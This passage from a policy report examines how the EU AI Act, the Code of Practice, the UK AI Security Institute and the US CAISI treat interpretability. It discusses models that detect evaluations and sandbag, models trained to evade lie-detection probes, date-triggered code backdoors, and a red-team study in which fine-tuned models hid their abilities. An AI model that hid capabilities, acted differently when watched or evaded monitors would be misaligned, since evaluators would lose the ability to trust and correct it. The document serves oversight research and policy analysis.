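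**Article 13** requires the provider to make the system "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy and known risks and, where applicable, include information that helps to explain its output. For the loan model, the instructions might explain that 70% is the estimated chance of default, warn that the model is less accurate for young applicants, and show the loan officer how to read a chart of the inputs that raised the score. This is interpretation in NIST's sense, which concerns what an output means to the person using it.

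Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it. They must be able to understand its limits, resist automation bias, and override or stop it. They must also be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account "for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". No other binding article comes as close to naming interpretability tools. But the clause mentions only available tools, so the provider does not have to invent one if no good tool exists for a particular neural network.

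**Article 86** requires the deployer to give anyone significantly harmed by a decision, if they ask, "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. If the refused loan applicant asked, the bank might reply that the model put her risk at 70%, that a loan officer applied the usual cut-off of 25%, and that the 48-month term counted most against her. That goes further than the American lending rule, which does not require the bank to describe the model's role. She still might not learn that the network had used the loan's length to estimate her age, because the bank might not know.

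Article 86 does not cover critical infrastructure, and it applies only where EU law does not already grant the same right. Data protection law often grants it when a decision is fully automated. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case where a phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula would not be sufficient. It suggested that explaining how different data would have changed the result might be enough. Anyone who can rerun the model with altered inputs can find this out without examining its internals, so even under this fairly generous reading, a black-box method might be enough.

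Article 13 lists what the provider of a high-risk system must give deployers, and nothing on the list requires a study of the model's internal computations. The Act's recital 72 states that deployers should be able to understand how a high-risk system works. A lawyer could cite it to argue for a broader reading of Article 13, but recitals only help courts interpret a law and cannot create duties. Lawmakers had a practical reason not to require a full explanation, since researchers cannot yet fully explain a large neural network and such a duty would have banned these networks from lending, hiring and the other listed uses.

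### When these rules apply

The EU postponed Articles 13 and 14 less than a week before they were due to take effect. According to the National Law Review, the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 or the "Digital Omnibus on AI", entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the date for Annex III systems, including credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems built into regulated products such as medical devices have until 2 August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the delay is meant to ensure that companies have the necessary standards and guidelines before the requirements start.

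Those standards may settle what "sufficiently transparent" means in practice, because a company that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. For example, a standard could include a test of whether an explanation matches the model's behaviour.

It is less clear when the right to an explanation in Article 86 began to apply. The amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* delays Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, but Article 86 is in a different chapter. The law firm Steptoe notes that the Omnibus does not change the dates of obligations it does not specifically address. On that basis, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026.

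A bank could argue that no credit model is legally high-risk until December 2027, because Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in the postponed part. Article 86 would then have nothing to apply to yet. The applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that lawmakers could have added Article 86 to the timetable if they had wanted to delay it. Her reading fits the text a little better, but the bank's fits the purpose of the delay. Until a court decides, an applicant who was refused by a fully automated decision has a safer claim under data protection law.

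### The law behind the Code

The rules for general-purpose models are in a different part of the Act. The Act classifies the most capable models as having "systemic risk", and presumes that a model is among them if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. This threshold is a tenth of the one above which Biden's executive order required reports.

Article 55 gives the providers of these models four duties:

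- evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial tests
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including their sources
- track serious incidents and report them
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack

Article 56 directs the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, to encourage companies and others to draw up codes that explain how to meet these duties. A company may rely on such a code to show that it complies until an official standard replaces the code.

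The Code has three chapters. The first two, on transparency and copyright, apply to general-purpose models broadly. In the Code, transparency means documentation, for which the European Commission provides a form. The third, on safety and security, applies only to the few companies subject to Article 55. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called this chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models.

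### What the safety chapter contains

The AI Office appointed independent experts to chair the working groups, and they wrote the chapter. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out ten commitments, each with more detailed measures, followed by a glossary and four appendices. Signatories promise to do what a measure states they "will" do. Many measures also list examples, which a company can usually replace with its own methods.

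The table compares the terms closest to interpretability in the final chapter and in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025).

| Term | Third draft | Final chapter | Force in the final chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Absent | Absent | None |
| White-box | "grey- and white-box access" for evaluators, as necessary | Absent | None |
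| Internals | Absent, but "inner workings" appears in the definition of grey-box access | Absent, but "inner workings" appears in the glossary | Example of how to make an evaluation valid |
| Explainability | "Lack of model explainability or transparency" | "lack of appropriate model explainability or transparency" | Appendix entry on possible sources of risk |
| Chain-of-thought: access | Evaluators see outputs "including chain-of-thought reasoning" | Evaluators get "chains-of-thought" before release as appropriate, and after it if available | Promise, in an appendix and a measure |
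| Chain-of-thought: monitoring | Companies "shall" collect information on hidden chains-of-thought | "hidden chains-of-thought" | Example |
| Chain-of-thought: safety measures | Absent | Removing "unfaithful chain-of-thought traces" from training data; "transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning" | Two examples |
| Chain-of-thought: reporting | Absent | Whether the reasoning has become "less legible by humans" | Example |

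A chain of thought is the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. The final chapter mentions it seven times, far more than anything else in the table. Reading it is a black-box method, since the text is one of the model's outputs, and it may not match the computation that produced the answer. Samwald and colleagues warn about "unfaithful" traces and list reasoning that is representative of the model's inner workings as one sign of a valid evaluation. For interpretability researchers, checking whether the written reasoning is faithful would be an obvious use of white-box methods, but the chapter does not call for this.

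#### Access to activations

Appendix 3.4 contains the passage that matters most for interpretability, though it uses none of the words in the table's first four rows. It commits signatories to giving evaluation teams adequate access to the model, "including, as appropriate, access to model activations, gradients, logits" and chains of thought. Activations are the numbers that a network's units produce as it processes a prompt. Gradients measure how much a result would change if one of those numbers changed slightly. Activations and gradients make up much of the data used in mechanistic interpretability. The study of GPT-2 Small and bank complaints, for instance, relied on activations.

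The promise covers a company's own teams and the independent evaluators it must usually bring in before releasing a model. This goes beyond anything in the American documents, including the AI Forge rules.

The phrase "as appropriate" gives a company some discretion over how much access evaluators get. It could reasonably decide that a team testing whether a model gives useful advice on making a pathogen only needs to ask questions and grade the answers. It must also weigh the risk that wider access helps someone steal the model. But the company has to describe the access it gave in a report to the AI Office on each model, so the AI Office can ask why a team looking for deception wasn't given access to the activations.

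#### Explainability as a risk, and explanations after an accident

The Code mentions explainability only once, in a list of things that can make a model dangerous. Signatories take this list into account when they identify risks. It includes a lack of explainability alongside the vulnerability of the model's surroundings and its interactions with other AI systems. Every large model lacks explainability to some degree, so the entry does little to help companies tell one model from another. The final version added the word "appropriate", which made the entry even vaguer.

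The measures on serious incidents contain a stronger requirement for explanation. If a model helps to shut down a power station's control system, for example, its provider must submit a root cause analysis that describes the outputs that led to the incident and "the factors that contributed to their generation", including the inputs and any safety measures that failed. The final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

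This is close to what DARPA calls causal accountability. A provider could do much of the analysis by replaying the model's inputs. But if the same inputs usually produce harmless outputs, the replay may explain little, and an investigator would have a reason to examine the model's internals. The duty extends only to the best of the provider's knowledge, so the provider can admit that it does not know why the model acted as it did.

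### What the drafters added and dropped

The experts wrote three drafts before the final text. The first, which the European Commission published in November 2024, was by its own description "light in detail". Many respondents to the second draft, from December, complained that it did not explain what counted as sufficient access for outside evaluators. The experts answered them at length in the third draft, but cut much of that answer from the final version.

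In the third draft, white-box access meant that a model's "full weights, activations, and other technical details" were always available for inspection. Evaluators would get this access where a case-by-case assessment found it necessary. The final chapter names activations and gradients but not weights. Researchers can do a great deal without the weights, such as training a detector on the activations, but some methods that trace how one part of a network feeds another require them. Under the third draft, however, companies were to give evaluators the lowest level of access that would suffice, and the final chapter omits that rule. The final commitment is therefore vaguer than the draft's, but it is not clearly weaker.

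The loss of a research duty was more serious. The third draft required signatories to "advance the state of the art" in assessing and reducing risk, partly through exploratory research on new evaluation methods. A company could have met that requirement by funding interpretability research. The final chapter reduces that requirement to open-ended testing of the model. It mentions advancing the state of the art only in a recital, which says the chapter "should encourage" it.

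The requirement for safety measures changed similarly. The third draft required them to be "state-of-the-art" and proportionate, while the final version requires them to be "appropriate". The glossary defines "appropriate" to include best practices, the state of the art and more innovative methods.

The final Code gives outside researchers more access than the third draft, which offered them free access to models but did not mention chains of thought. Signatories promise that after a model's release, they will give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable version and to its chains of thought, if available.

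The final chapter does not explain these edits. Some respondents to the second draft had found several commitments too prescriptive, and the third draft had already removed numerical targets because companies could game them. The drafters probably removed "white-box" out of the same wish for flexibility. They kept activations and gradients, so they are unlikely to have turned against studying internals.

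### How a method that nobody names could become expected

Signatories promise "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations" for each systemic risk. They promise the same standard for techniques that draw out a model's full abilities and for those that reduce the risk of deception during tests. A recital adds that appropriate measures "will often require" at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

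The definition of "state of the art" therefore matters a great deal. In the third draft, a method was state of the art if the industry reasonably agreed that it was the most up-to-date, or if the AI Office confirmed in guidance that it was at the forefront. The AI Office could also list methods as insufficient. The final glossary defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". It defines best practice as what providers of these models accept as the best way to assess and reduce risks.

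Under the final wording, a company cannot defend itself by pointing out that its competitors don't use a method either. This makes the standard more demanding on paper but also harder to apply, because the text no longer specifies who decides what is at the forefront. The Code must still follow any guidance that the AI Office issues. A new interpretability result might be at the forefront of research and still be too fragile to base a decision on.

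The standard can also change after a model's release. A company must update its report if a development "materially" improves the state of the art of evaluation methods and gives the company reasonable grounds to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds. If a tool exposed hidden behaviour in one company's model, other companies might have to re-examine theirs.

#### One company's decision

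Every signatory to the Code of Practice must assess four risks: loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For example, a signatory about to release a model that can work unattended on its customers' software must assess the risk of losing control of it.

The company runs 1,000 tests in which the model could disable its own monitoring, and it never does. But in 150 of the tests, the model's chain of thought mentions that it may be in an evaluation. The model might be behaving well only because it has detected signs that it is being observed. The Code's definition of deception includes detecting an evaluation and deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging.

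The company's interpretability team offers a probe, a small program that reads the model's activations and flags signs of deception. To test it, the team trained several models to hide their abilities. The probe caught 80 of 100 dishonest runs and wrongly flagged 5 of 100 honest ones. A second model that read the chains of thought caught only 55 of the dishonest runs.

The company would have to consider whether a less advanced method could rule out the risk. If the model could not disable its monitoring even after the company had trained it to try, the company could stop there. This model can disable it, so the exception for risks ruled out this way does not apply.

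It would then consider whether such probes are at the forefront of the field. The test results suggest that this probe is. Leading developers have also examined their models' internals for the same purpose. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested and checked whether it behaved worse.

The Code also requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, and the probe seems weaker by this standard. A model trained to lie may differ internally from one that learned to lie by accident. False alarms are also a problem. If 1 run in 100 is dishonest, then 10,000 runs contain 100 dishonest ones, of which the probe catches 80. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 honest runs, or 495, so only about one flag in seven is correct. The probe can help the company choose which runs to examine closely, but a lack of flags would not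 show that the model is safe.

The cautious choice is to use the probe alongside the other tests and record its limits in the report to the AI Office. The company could also defend leaving the probe out. Samwald and colleagues list extra computing time, better tools, fine-tuning and careful prompts as examples of ways to reduce deception in tests, and none of these involves looking at activations. As the Code stands, the company has to seriously consider the probe but probably does not have to use it. That defence would be weaker if competitors adopted probes, and much weaker if a probe caught a real deception that every behavioural test had missed.

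### Who signed and what they gain

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, according to the Commission's page as quoted by AI for Less Suffering, a website that collects source documents. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

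*EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from AI, Data & Analytics Network, reports that signatories get "a reduced administrative burden and increased legal certainty". The law firm Gilbert + Tobin explains that a company that does not sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act. The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

Companies that refuse to sign the Code must still meet the "state of the art" standard, because it is in Article 55 of the Act itself. Meta, which refused to sign, would have to justify its evaluation methods to the Commission without relying on the Code's list of acceptable examples. Signatories can use that list and have a say in how the AI Office applies the Code. They have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to keep the Code's application consistent. The taskforce would be a natural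 place to settle whether "state-of-the-art" evaluation includes examining a model's activations, though its members would include the companies that would have to pay for that work.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties in Article 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its powers since then include requests for information, access to models and recalls, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus also expanded the AI Office's enforcement role.

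The Commission's power to demand access to models is the most relevant one for interpretability. Under Article 92, the Commission or independent experts it appoints can evaluate a model if the company's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API lets outsiders send queries to a model, so the rest of that phrase must allow for more than queries. The Commission could argue that it covers activations and weights. The American order of June 2026, by contrast, relies on voluntary access.

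The Commission can fine a company for breaking the Act or obstructing the Commission. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Breaking the Code is not an offence in itself, but a signatory that ignored its commitments could no longer use the Code as evidence of compliance and would have to find other evidence.

Outsiders may not hear about the first uses of these powers. The Commission can request documents from a company without announcing it, and before imposing a fine it must send the company its preliminary findings and hear the reply. Four months is a short time to complete these steps. A dispute about interpretability tools would probably also start in private, with the Commission asking why a company's report on a model relied only on behavioural tests.

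### European research money

Neither the Act nor the Code funds interpretability research. The EU pays for it mainly through Horizon Europe, its general research programme. In 2024 the Commission opened a Horizon competition on "Explainable and Robust AI" with a budget of about €15 million. Researchers could apply to study the internals of neural networks, write better explanations for users or make systems more reliable. Interpretability therefore shared the budget with other topics, as it did in the American programmes. The funding predates the final Code and was not a response to it.

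In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help for the AI Office. The contracts covered the Code's four main risks, wider social risks and software for testing AI agents. None was specifically for interpretability, although a contractor working on loss of control might use it.

The largest effect on spending may come through the companies that sign the Code. They have to give their evaluators enough staff, computing power and time, and the Code treats 20 working days as enough time in most cases. If some of the evaluation work involves model activations, the companies will be paying for applied interpretability research without any public competition for the funding, and will decide how much of it to publish.

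### The Act and the Code under the four questions

| Question | AI Act | Code's safety chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act, and how strong is the wording? | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems, and providers of the most advanced models, all of whom "shall" comply | Signatories "will" carry out the measures, but many specific methods are examples |
| Is there money? | None for interpretability research | None; companies pay for their own evaluations |
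| Can an authority check and penalise failure? | Yes. Fines for breaching Articles 13, 14 and 55 reach 3% of turnover or €15 million; national law sets the penalties for Article 86 | The AI Office can check reports and ask for records, but can fine a company only under the Act |
| What has followed? | Articles 13 and 14 postponed to December 2027 or later; powers over advanced models in force since August 2026 | Most leading Western developers signed, and a taskforce with the AI Office now discusses how to apply it |

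Articles 13, 14 and 86 of the AI Act require steps to help people interpret and understand outputs and decisions, although Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet. Article 55, which already applies, requires evaluating models and reducing their risks. None of these articles requires interpretability research. The closest provision in the Act or the Code is a commitment in the Code to give access to activations and gradients. The AI Office can check whether companies keep this commitment, but they have to keep it only "as appropriate".

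## The UK AI Security Institute's agenda and grants

The UK's AI Security Institute relies on money, more than 100 technical staff and its working relationships with the leading developers. It cannot fine a company or order it to hand over a model. Through a fund called the Alignment Project, the institute has awarded more than £27 million for research on making AI systems do what people intend. The fund's agenda includes interpretability as a separate research area, but the institute has not announced that any share of the money is reserved for it. By August 2026, the institute no longer expected to hold a second round of grants that year.

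### How interpretability entered the institute's documents

The UK government founded the institute in November 2023. The government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), contains neither "interpretability" nor "explainability". The government wanted the institute to test advanced models, including for the ability to deceive their operators, and to research better tests and safer systems. It admitted that evaluations might not reveal the limits of what a model can do. The paper's examples of research include analysing training data for bias and reducing filter bubbles, although examining the model's internals would have been an obvious response to that problem with evaluations.

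The AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, when the government strengthened its focus on security, according to techUK's *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025). The institute's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, a statement on technical solutions from around that spring, lists "interpretability for worst-case guarantees" as one of three problems that alignment methods have to solve together.

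Training can show that a model rarely makes mistakes without showing that the mistakes are harmless. Suppose developers train a model until no more than 1 answer in 1,000 is bad. If the bad answers are random slips, users can probably tolerate them. But the model might misbehave every time it gets one particular kind of request, which makes up 1 in 10,000 requests. Its error rate would be 0.01%, well inside the limit, and a test of 1,000 typical requests would have a 90% chance of missing the dangerous kind. The institute wants a way to rule out such patterns, and looking inside the model is a candidate because sampling its answers detects them so poorly.

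The AI Security Institute published its full research agenda, *Our Research Agenda*, on 6 May 2025. It has ten chapters, on subjects from cyberattacks to alignment, but none on interpretability. The word appears twice, both times in the alignment chapter. One passage concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it tries. A model gets no feedback on anything it never tries in training, so the institute hopes that interpretability and learning theory can help guarantee that models explore enough.

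The other passage is about "eliciting bad contexts", which means using the model itself to find the situations in which it would behave maliciously. For example, a model might write safe software until it sees a date after its release, then start inserting security holes. Testers who never change the date would miss this. A researcher might look for the internal activity that accompanies sabotage and work back to an input that triggers it. This approach appeals to the institute partly because it would not require "full neural network decompilation", or turning the whole network into something a person could read.

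The chapter on autonomous systems also covers white-box methods, as a check on tests. The institute is worried about sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, and is studying probes for deception alongside black-box lie detection and chain-of-thought monitoring. It considers comparing these approaches essential, since each might work better in different situations. So in the institute's main agenda, interpretability is part of the work on evaluation and alignment, not a separate programme.

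### The agenda for outside researchers

The institute went much further in the agenda it wrote for applicants to the Alignment Project. One page of that agenda, *Interpretability*, sets out four groups of problems under the summary "Access internal mechanisms to spot deception." The page is more technical than DARPA's list for AI Forge and more clearly about model internals.

The first group concerns lie detection. Suppose an airline's chatbot tells a passenger that her flight is on time when it isn't, and a probe flags the statement. The probe might have detected an intention to deceive her, but it might also have detected the statement's falsity, the model's uncertainty, or the model's estimate of what the passenger believes. To tell these apart, a researcher needs cases where they don't occur together, such as an honest mistake or a true statement chosen to mislead.

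The institute also asks what happens when developers train models against a lie-detection probe. If a developer rewards a model whenever the probe detects no lie, the model may become more honest, or it may learn to lie in a way the probe misses. The probe's readings would look the same in both cases. Developers can also train against the probe by accident, if its outputs leak into the training data.

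A second group of problems concerns whether current methods will work on future models. One popular method uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Sparse autoencoders take a lot of compute to train, and their features can miss cases they appear to cover. For example, a feature that seems to respond to any mention of explosives might not activate for one compound because a more specific feature activates instead, so a monitor that relied on the general feature would miss that compound.

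Researchers usually work out what a feature means by highlighting the words that activate it. This may stop working if models do most of their reasoning in internal numbers rather than in text. Very capable models may also use concepts that people don't have. The institute suggests practising on superhuman chess programs and models of biology, which may already use such concepts.

The third group is about changing a model's internal activity while it runs. The institute acknowledges that nobody has yet shown such a method to be reliable. With a reliable method, testers could suppress a model's awareness of being tested, draw out abilities it was hiding, or stop it from refusing questions that measure dangerous knowledge. The institute also proposes rewriting the test question, without changing the model, until the internal sign of test awareness fades. If the rewritten questions also worked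 on other models, white-box research on an open model could improve black-box tests of a closed one.

The fourth group is eliciting bad contexts. A solution would let developers train a model on the situations that would otherwise bring out its malicious behaviour, so that training more closely resembles real use.

Nearly all of these questions are about models that might deceive or resist the people in charge of them. The agenda has no obvious place for work on explaining decisions to the people they affect.

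### A test of hidden abilities

The institute does some of this research itself. *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, a job advertisement for its Model Transparency team, lists possible projects, including using probes and sparse autoencoders to detect misalignment that behavioural tests alone would not reveal. Other projects concern the chain of thought, including a benchmark of how well people or other models can monitor it.

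*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor et al., 2025), led by the institute's researchers, reports the kind of comparison that the May agenda had called for. A red team fine-tuned five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions. A blue team then had to identify the sandbagging models using black-box methods, white-box methods and further training.

The blue team could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the honest ones. The black-box methods failed because the red team had trained its models to imitate a weaker model, so their wrong answers looked like real ignorance. Further training was much better at recovering the hidden abilities, and a single correct demonstration of the task was enough to restore a sandbagging model's full performance. However, it sometimes also improved honest models, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

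Five models are too few to estimate how often any method would fail, and models trained to sandbag may not resemble ones that learned it by accident. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that white-box methods will soon settle whether a model is honest. It also weakens one practical argument for them, because a tester who only needs to know how capable a model is may be able to find out with a little extra training and no understanding of its activations. Interpretability matters more for finding out whether the model was hiding its abilities, which the blue team couldn't do reliably.

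### Who paid for the Alignment Project

The UK government launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million. Its press release, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, promises research on keeping AI systems "transparent" but does not mention interpretability. In the closest passage, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the project's funders, says it is urgent to better understand how AI systems work.

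£15 million was a lot of money for a small field. Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of such work, had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects the year before, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

In February 2026 the institute announced another £12 million from new and existing partners, bringing the total to £27 million. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that OpenAI contributed £5.6 million. The table compares the published amounts with the total, assuming the total includes the Canadian money.

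| Funder | Published amount | Share of £27 million |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | £5.6 million | 21% |
| Amazon Web Services | Up to £5 million in computing credits | Up to 19%, if the total includes credits |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$1 million, about £550,000 | 2% |
| Everyone else, including the UK government | No breakdown | Between 59% and 77% |

The Alignment Project's other backers include two British public research funders, Australia's AI Safety Institute, Microsoft, Anthropic and several philanthropic and investment funds. The AI Security Institute lists the backers on the project's website without amounts, and the government did not give its own share in either announcement. It is therefore unclear whether most of the money in this government-run fund comes from the government.

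The companies' share raises the same question of independence as their role in AI Forge. The institute had expert reviewers and a moderation board assess the full proposals, which offers some protection, but a company could still influence the field by deciding whether to contribute again.

Canada's contribution funds Canadian projects directly rather than going into a common pot. The Canadian AI Safety Institute provides the money through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*. It supports four projects at up to C$165,000 a year each (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). At the full rate the four would cost C$660,000 a year, so the money would last about 18 months. Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang lead two of the projects, which their Alberta institute, Amii (2026), says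 aim to make advanced AI more trustworthy and secure.

### Sixty winners

Researchers had six weeks to submit a first application, according to the UK government's *The Alignment Project*. Unlike AI Forge, the fund was open to universities, nonprofits and companies from abroad. The institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, a success rate of about 7%. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that the winners come from eight countries.

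The average award was about £450,000 (£27 million divided by 60), and individual grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. The average is approximate because both totals are rounded and because, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, an award can combine cash with computing credits. If the £27 million included the full £5 million of Amazon credits, the average without them would be about £367,000.

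It is harder to establish how much of this went to interpretability, because the institute's announcement names the winners but has no breakdown by research area. The institute describes the portfolio as spanning fields "like mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and more". Any count also depends on what qualifies as interpretability. A strict rule would include a project only if its description includes plans to read or change a neural network's internal activity. A broad rule would add systems whose designers try to make the reasoning readable from the start. The table applies both rules to six of the awards, three that the institute chose as illustrations and three that the winners' institutions announced.

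| Project | Strict rule | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|
| Test awareness, ELLIS Institute Tübingen | Yes | Yes |
| Scientist AI, LawZero | No | Yes |
| Economic design of rules and incentives for AI, Yale and MIT | No | No |
| More predictable training methods, Stanford | No | No |
| A mathematical model of how misalignment arises, Stanford | No | No |
| Data needed to reflect people's honest preferences, Stanford | No | No |

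One of the six awards qualifies under the strict rule and two qualify under the broad one. The six were picked for publicity, so they are a poor basis for estimating how many of the other 54 qualify, but they show that not all of the £27 million for alignment is for interpretability. At the average award size, each additional qualifying project would add about £450,000 to the interpretability total.

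The Tübingen project fits the interpretability agenda closely. Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping will study how models detect that they are being tested and how to counteract that detection. They plan to release probing methods and code for steering models as open source. The grant pays for five researchers to work full time for two years, according to the ELLIS Institute (2026). The AI Security Institute had already cited Abdelnabi's earlier work on test awareness in its agenda.

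The work of LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is a borderline case of interpretability research. Its system has one component that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them, and they communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. As with a chain of thought, the words may not reflect the system's actual reasoning. The Stanford awards described in Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* are for work on misalignment and preferences, which is more clearly outside interpretability.

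#### The second round and the smaller grants

In February 2026, the government expected a second round of the Alignment Project to open that summer. The institute repeated this in a notice to applicants in *Our priority research areas*. By August, however, the institute stated on the project's home page, *The Alignment Project*, that applications were closed and that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". It still expected to offer other academic grants.

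The institute gave no reason there, but the first round may have used up the money. In February the government said that £27 million was available for the fund, with another round to come. According to the home page, more than £27 million has already been awarded in the first round. If both statements are accurate, a second round would have needed new contributions.

The AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes two smaller schemes that the institute has run. The Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project for work on unsolved problems in AI safety and security. Interpretability researchers could apply, since the institute named the fund in the same statement that called for interpretability with worst-case guarantees. The Systemic Safety Grants are less likely to fund interpretability. According to the institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*, they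 went to 20 projects on protecting infrastructure and services such as hospitals, financial markets and transport, at up to £200,000 each, or no more than £4 million in total.

### What developers let the institute see

The government wrote in the founding paper that the institute is "not a regulator". It does not certify models as safe or take responsibility for decisions to release them, and developers share information with it voluntarily. Leading companies had promised the institute's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, "priority access" to their models, but the government said only that it would seek the same for the institute.

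The institute nevertheless has more access than an ordinary customer. It says it tests models before release and has privileged access to some companies' fine-tuning services. It also advertises "unique access to reasoning traces from multiple labs", which companies often hide from the public. This lets its staff compare how readable different companies' models are, which no single company could easily do. The fine-tuning access is useful because further training was the method that recovered hidden abilities in the sandbagging study.

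None of this requires a company to reveal its model's activations or weights, and the research agenda doesn't mention such access to closed models. The institute's staff can do their white-box work on models with public weights. The EU's Code goes further by including a qualified promise of access to activations.

City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* reported that some researchers doubted from the start that a voluntary coalition could keep up while private companies control access to the most powerful systems. Their objection applies to some of the Alignment Project's research more than the rest. An economist studying incentives needs no access to any model, and Tübingen's researchers can learn a good deal from open ones. But a lie detector that works on an open model may fail on a more capable closed one, and the institute's agenda includes the question of whether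 such methods carry over. As with AI Forge, researchers with a grant still cannot get the activations needed to answer that question unless the company agrees.

Under a voluntary arrangement, the institute can start work without a new law, and a company may be more willing to show unreleased models to testers who can't punish it. But the company can also refuse a particular experiment or end its cooperation without penalty from the institute.

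### Funding without an obligation

The institute's research agendas are not binding. They mostly describe what it "expects" or "anticipates" doing, and it can change its priorities without asking Parliament. Only the researchers who accept grants take on obligations. They sign funding agreements, and the Challenge Fund normally pays them monthly in arrears, subject to reports on their milestones. The institute could withhold payment from a team that failed to deliver, but would face no penalty itself if it funded no interpretability research.

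The Alignment Project is still a funding commitment, because it held an open competition, published the total and named interpretability among the subjects it would fund. That makes it a firmer commitment than AI Forge, though AI Forge may prove larger.

In 2023 the government promised to continue the institute's annual funding for the rest of the decade, as long as the institute could show that it still needed the money. The Tübingen grant was announced in February 2026 and lasts two years, so its final results may not arrive until 2028.

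## The United States institute and the joint documents of the safety institutes

The American counterpart of the UK institute has had three names since 2023 and has not listed interpretability among its stated goals under any of them. In its published evaluations, it tests models from the outside, even when it has their weights on its own servers. The international network that both institutes belong to also focuses on testing. Groups of experts wrote the joint documents that directly discuss interpretability. Governments hosted or nominated these experts but did not adopt their conclusions as policy.

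### The AI Safety Institute

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it at NIST. In its May 2024 strategy, the institute set three goals: to advance the science of AI safety, to develop and spread safety practices, and to support cooperation in the field. None of the goals mentions interpretability, though the first is broad enough to allow research on it.

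In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. By the end of the year it had tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 with the UK institute. The testers used black-box methods, asking the models questions and having them carry out tasks as agents, and compared the results with those of earlier models.

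### CAISI and its Chinese models

In June 2025 the Trump administration turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* lists six tasks for CAISI, including helping industry with voluntary standards, comparing American and foreign AI, and opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. The statement doesn't mention interpretability. CAISI's national security tests are to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", which testers can measure with black-box methods.

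One of CAISI's six tasks, assessing foreign models for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior", would be easier with white-box methods. A backdoor is hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger, such as a date in the prompt that makes a coding model start inserting security holes. Testers who don't know the trigger can search the model's internals if they have the weights, although no method is sure to find every backdoor.

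CAISI was in a good position to try this because most of its published evaluations concern Chinese models with public weights. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that staff download the weights of DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models and run them on CAISI's own cloud servers. They can therefore examine the models' activations without the developers' permission. But neither this assessment nor the one of DeepSeek V4 Pro two months earlier reports any white-box results.

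#### What the scores measure

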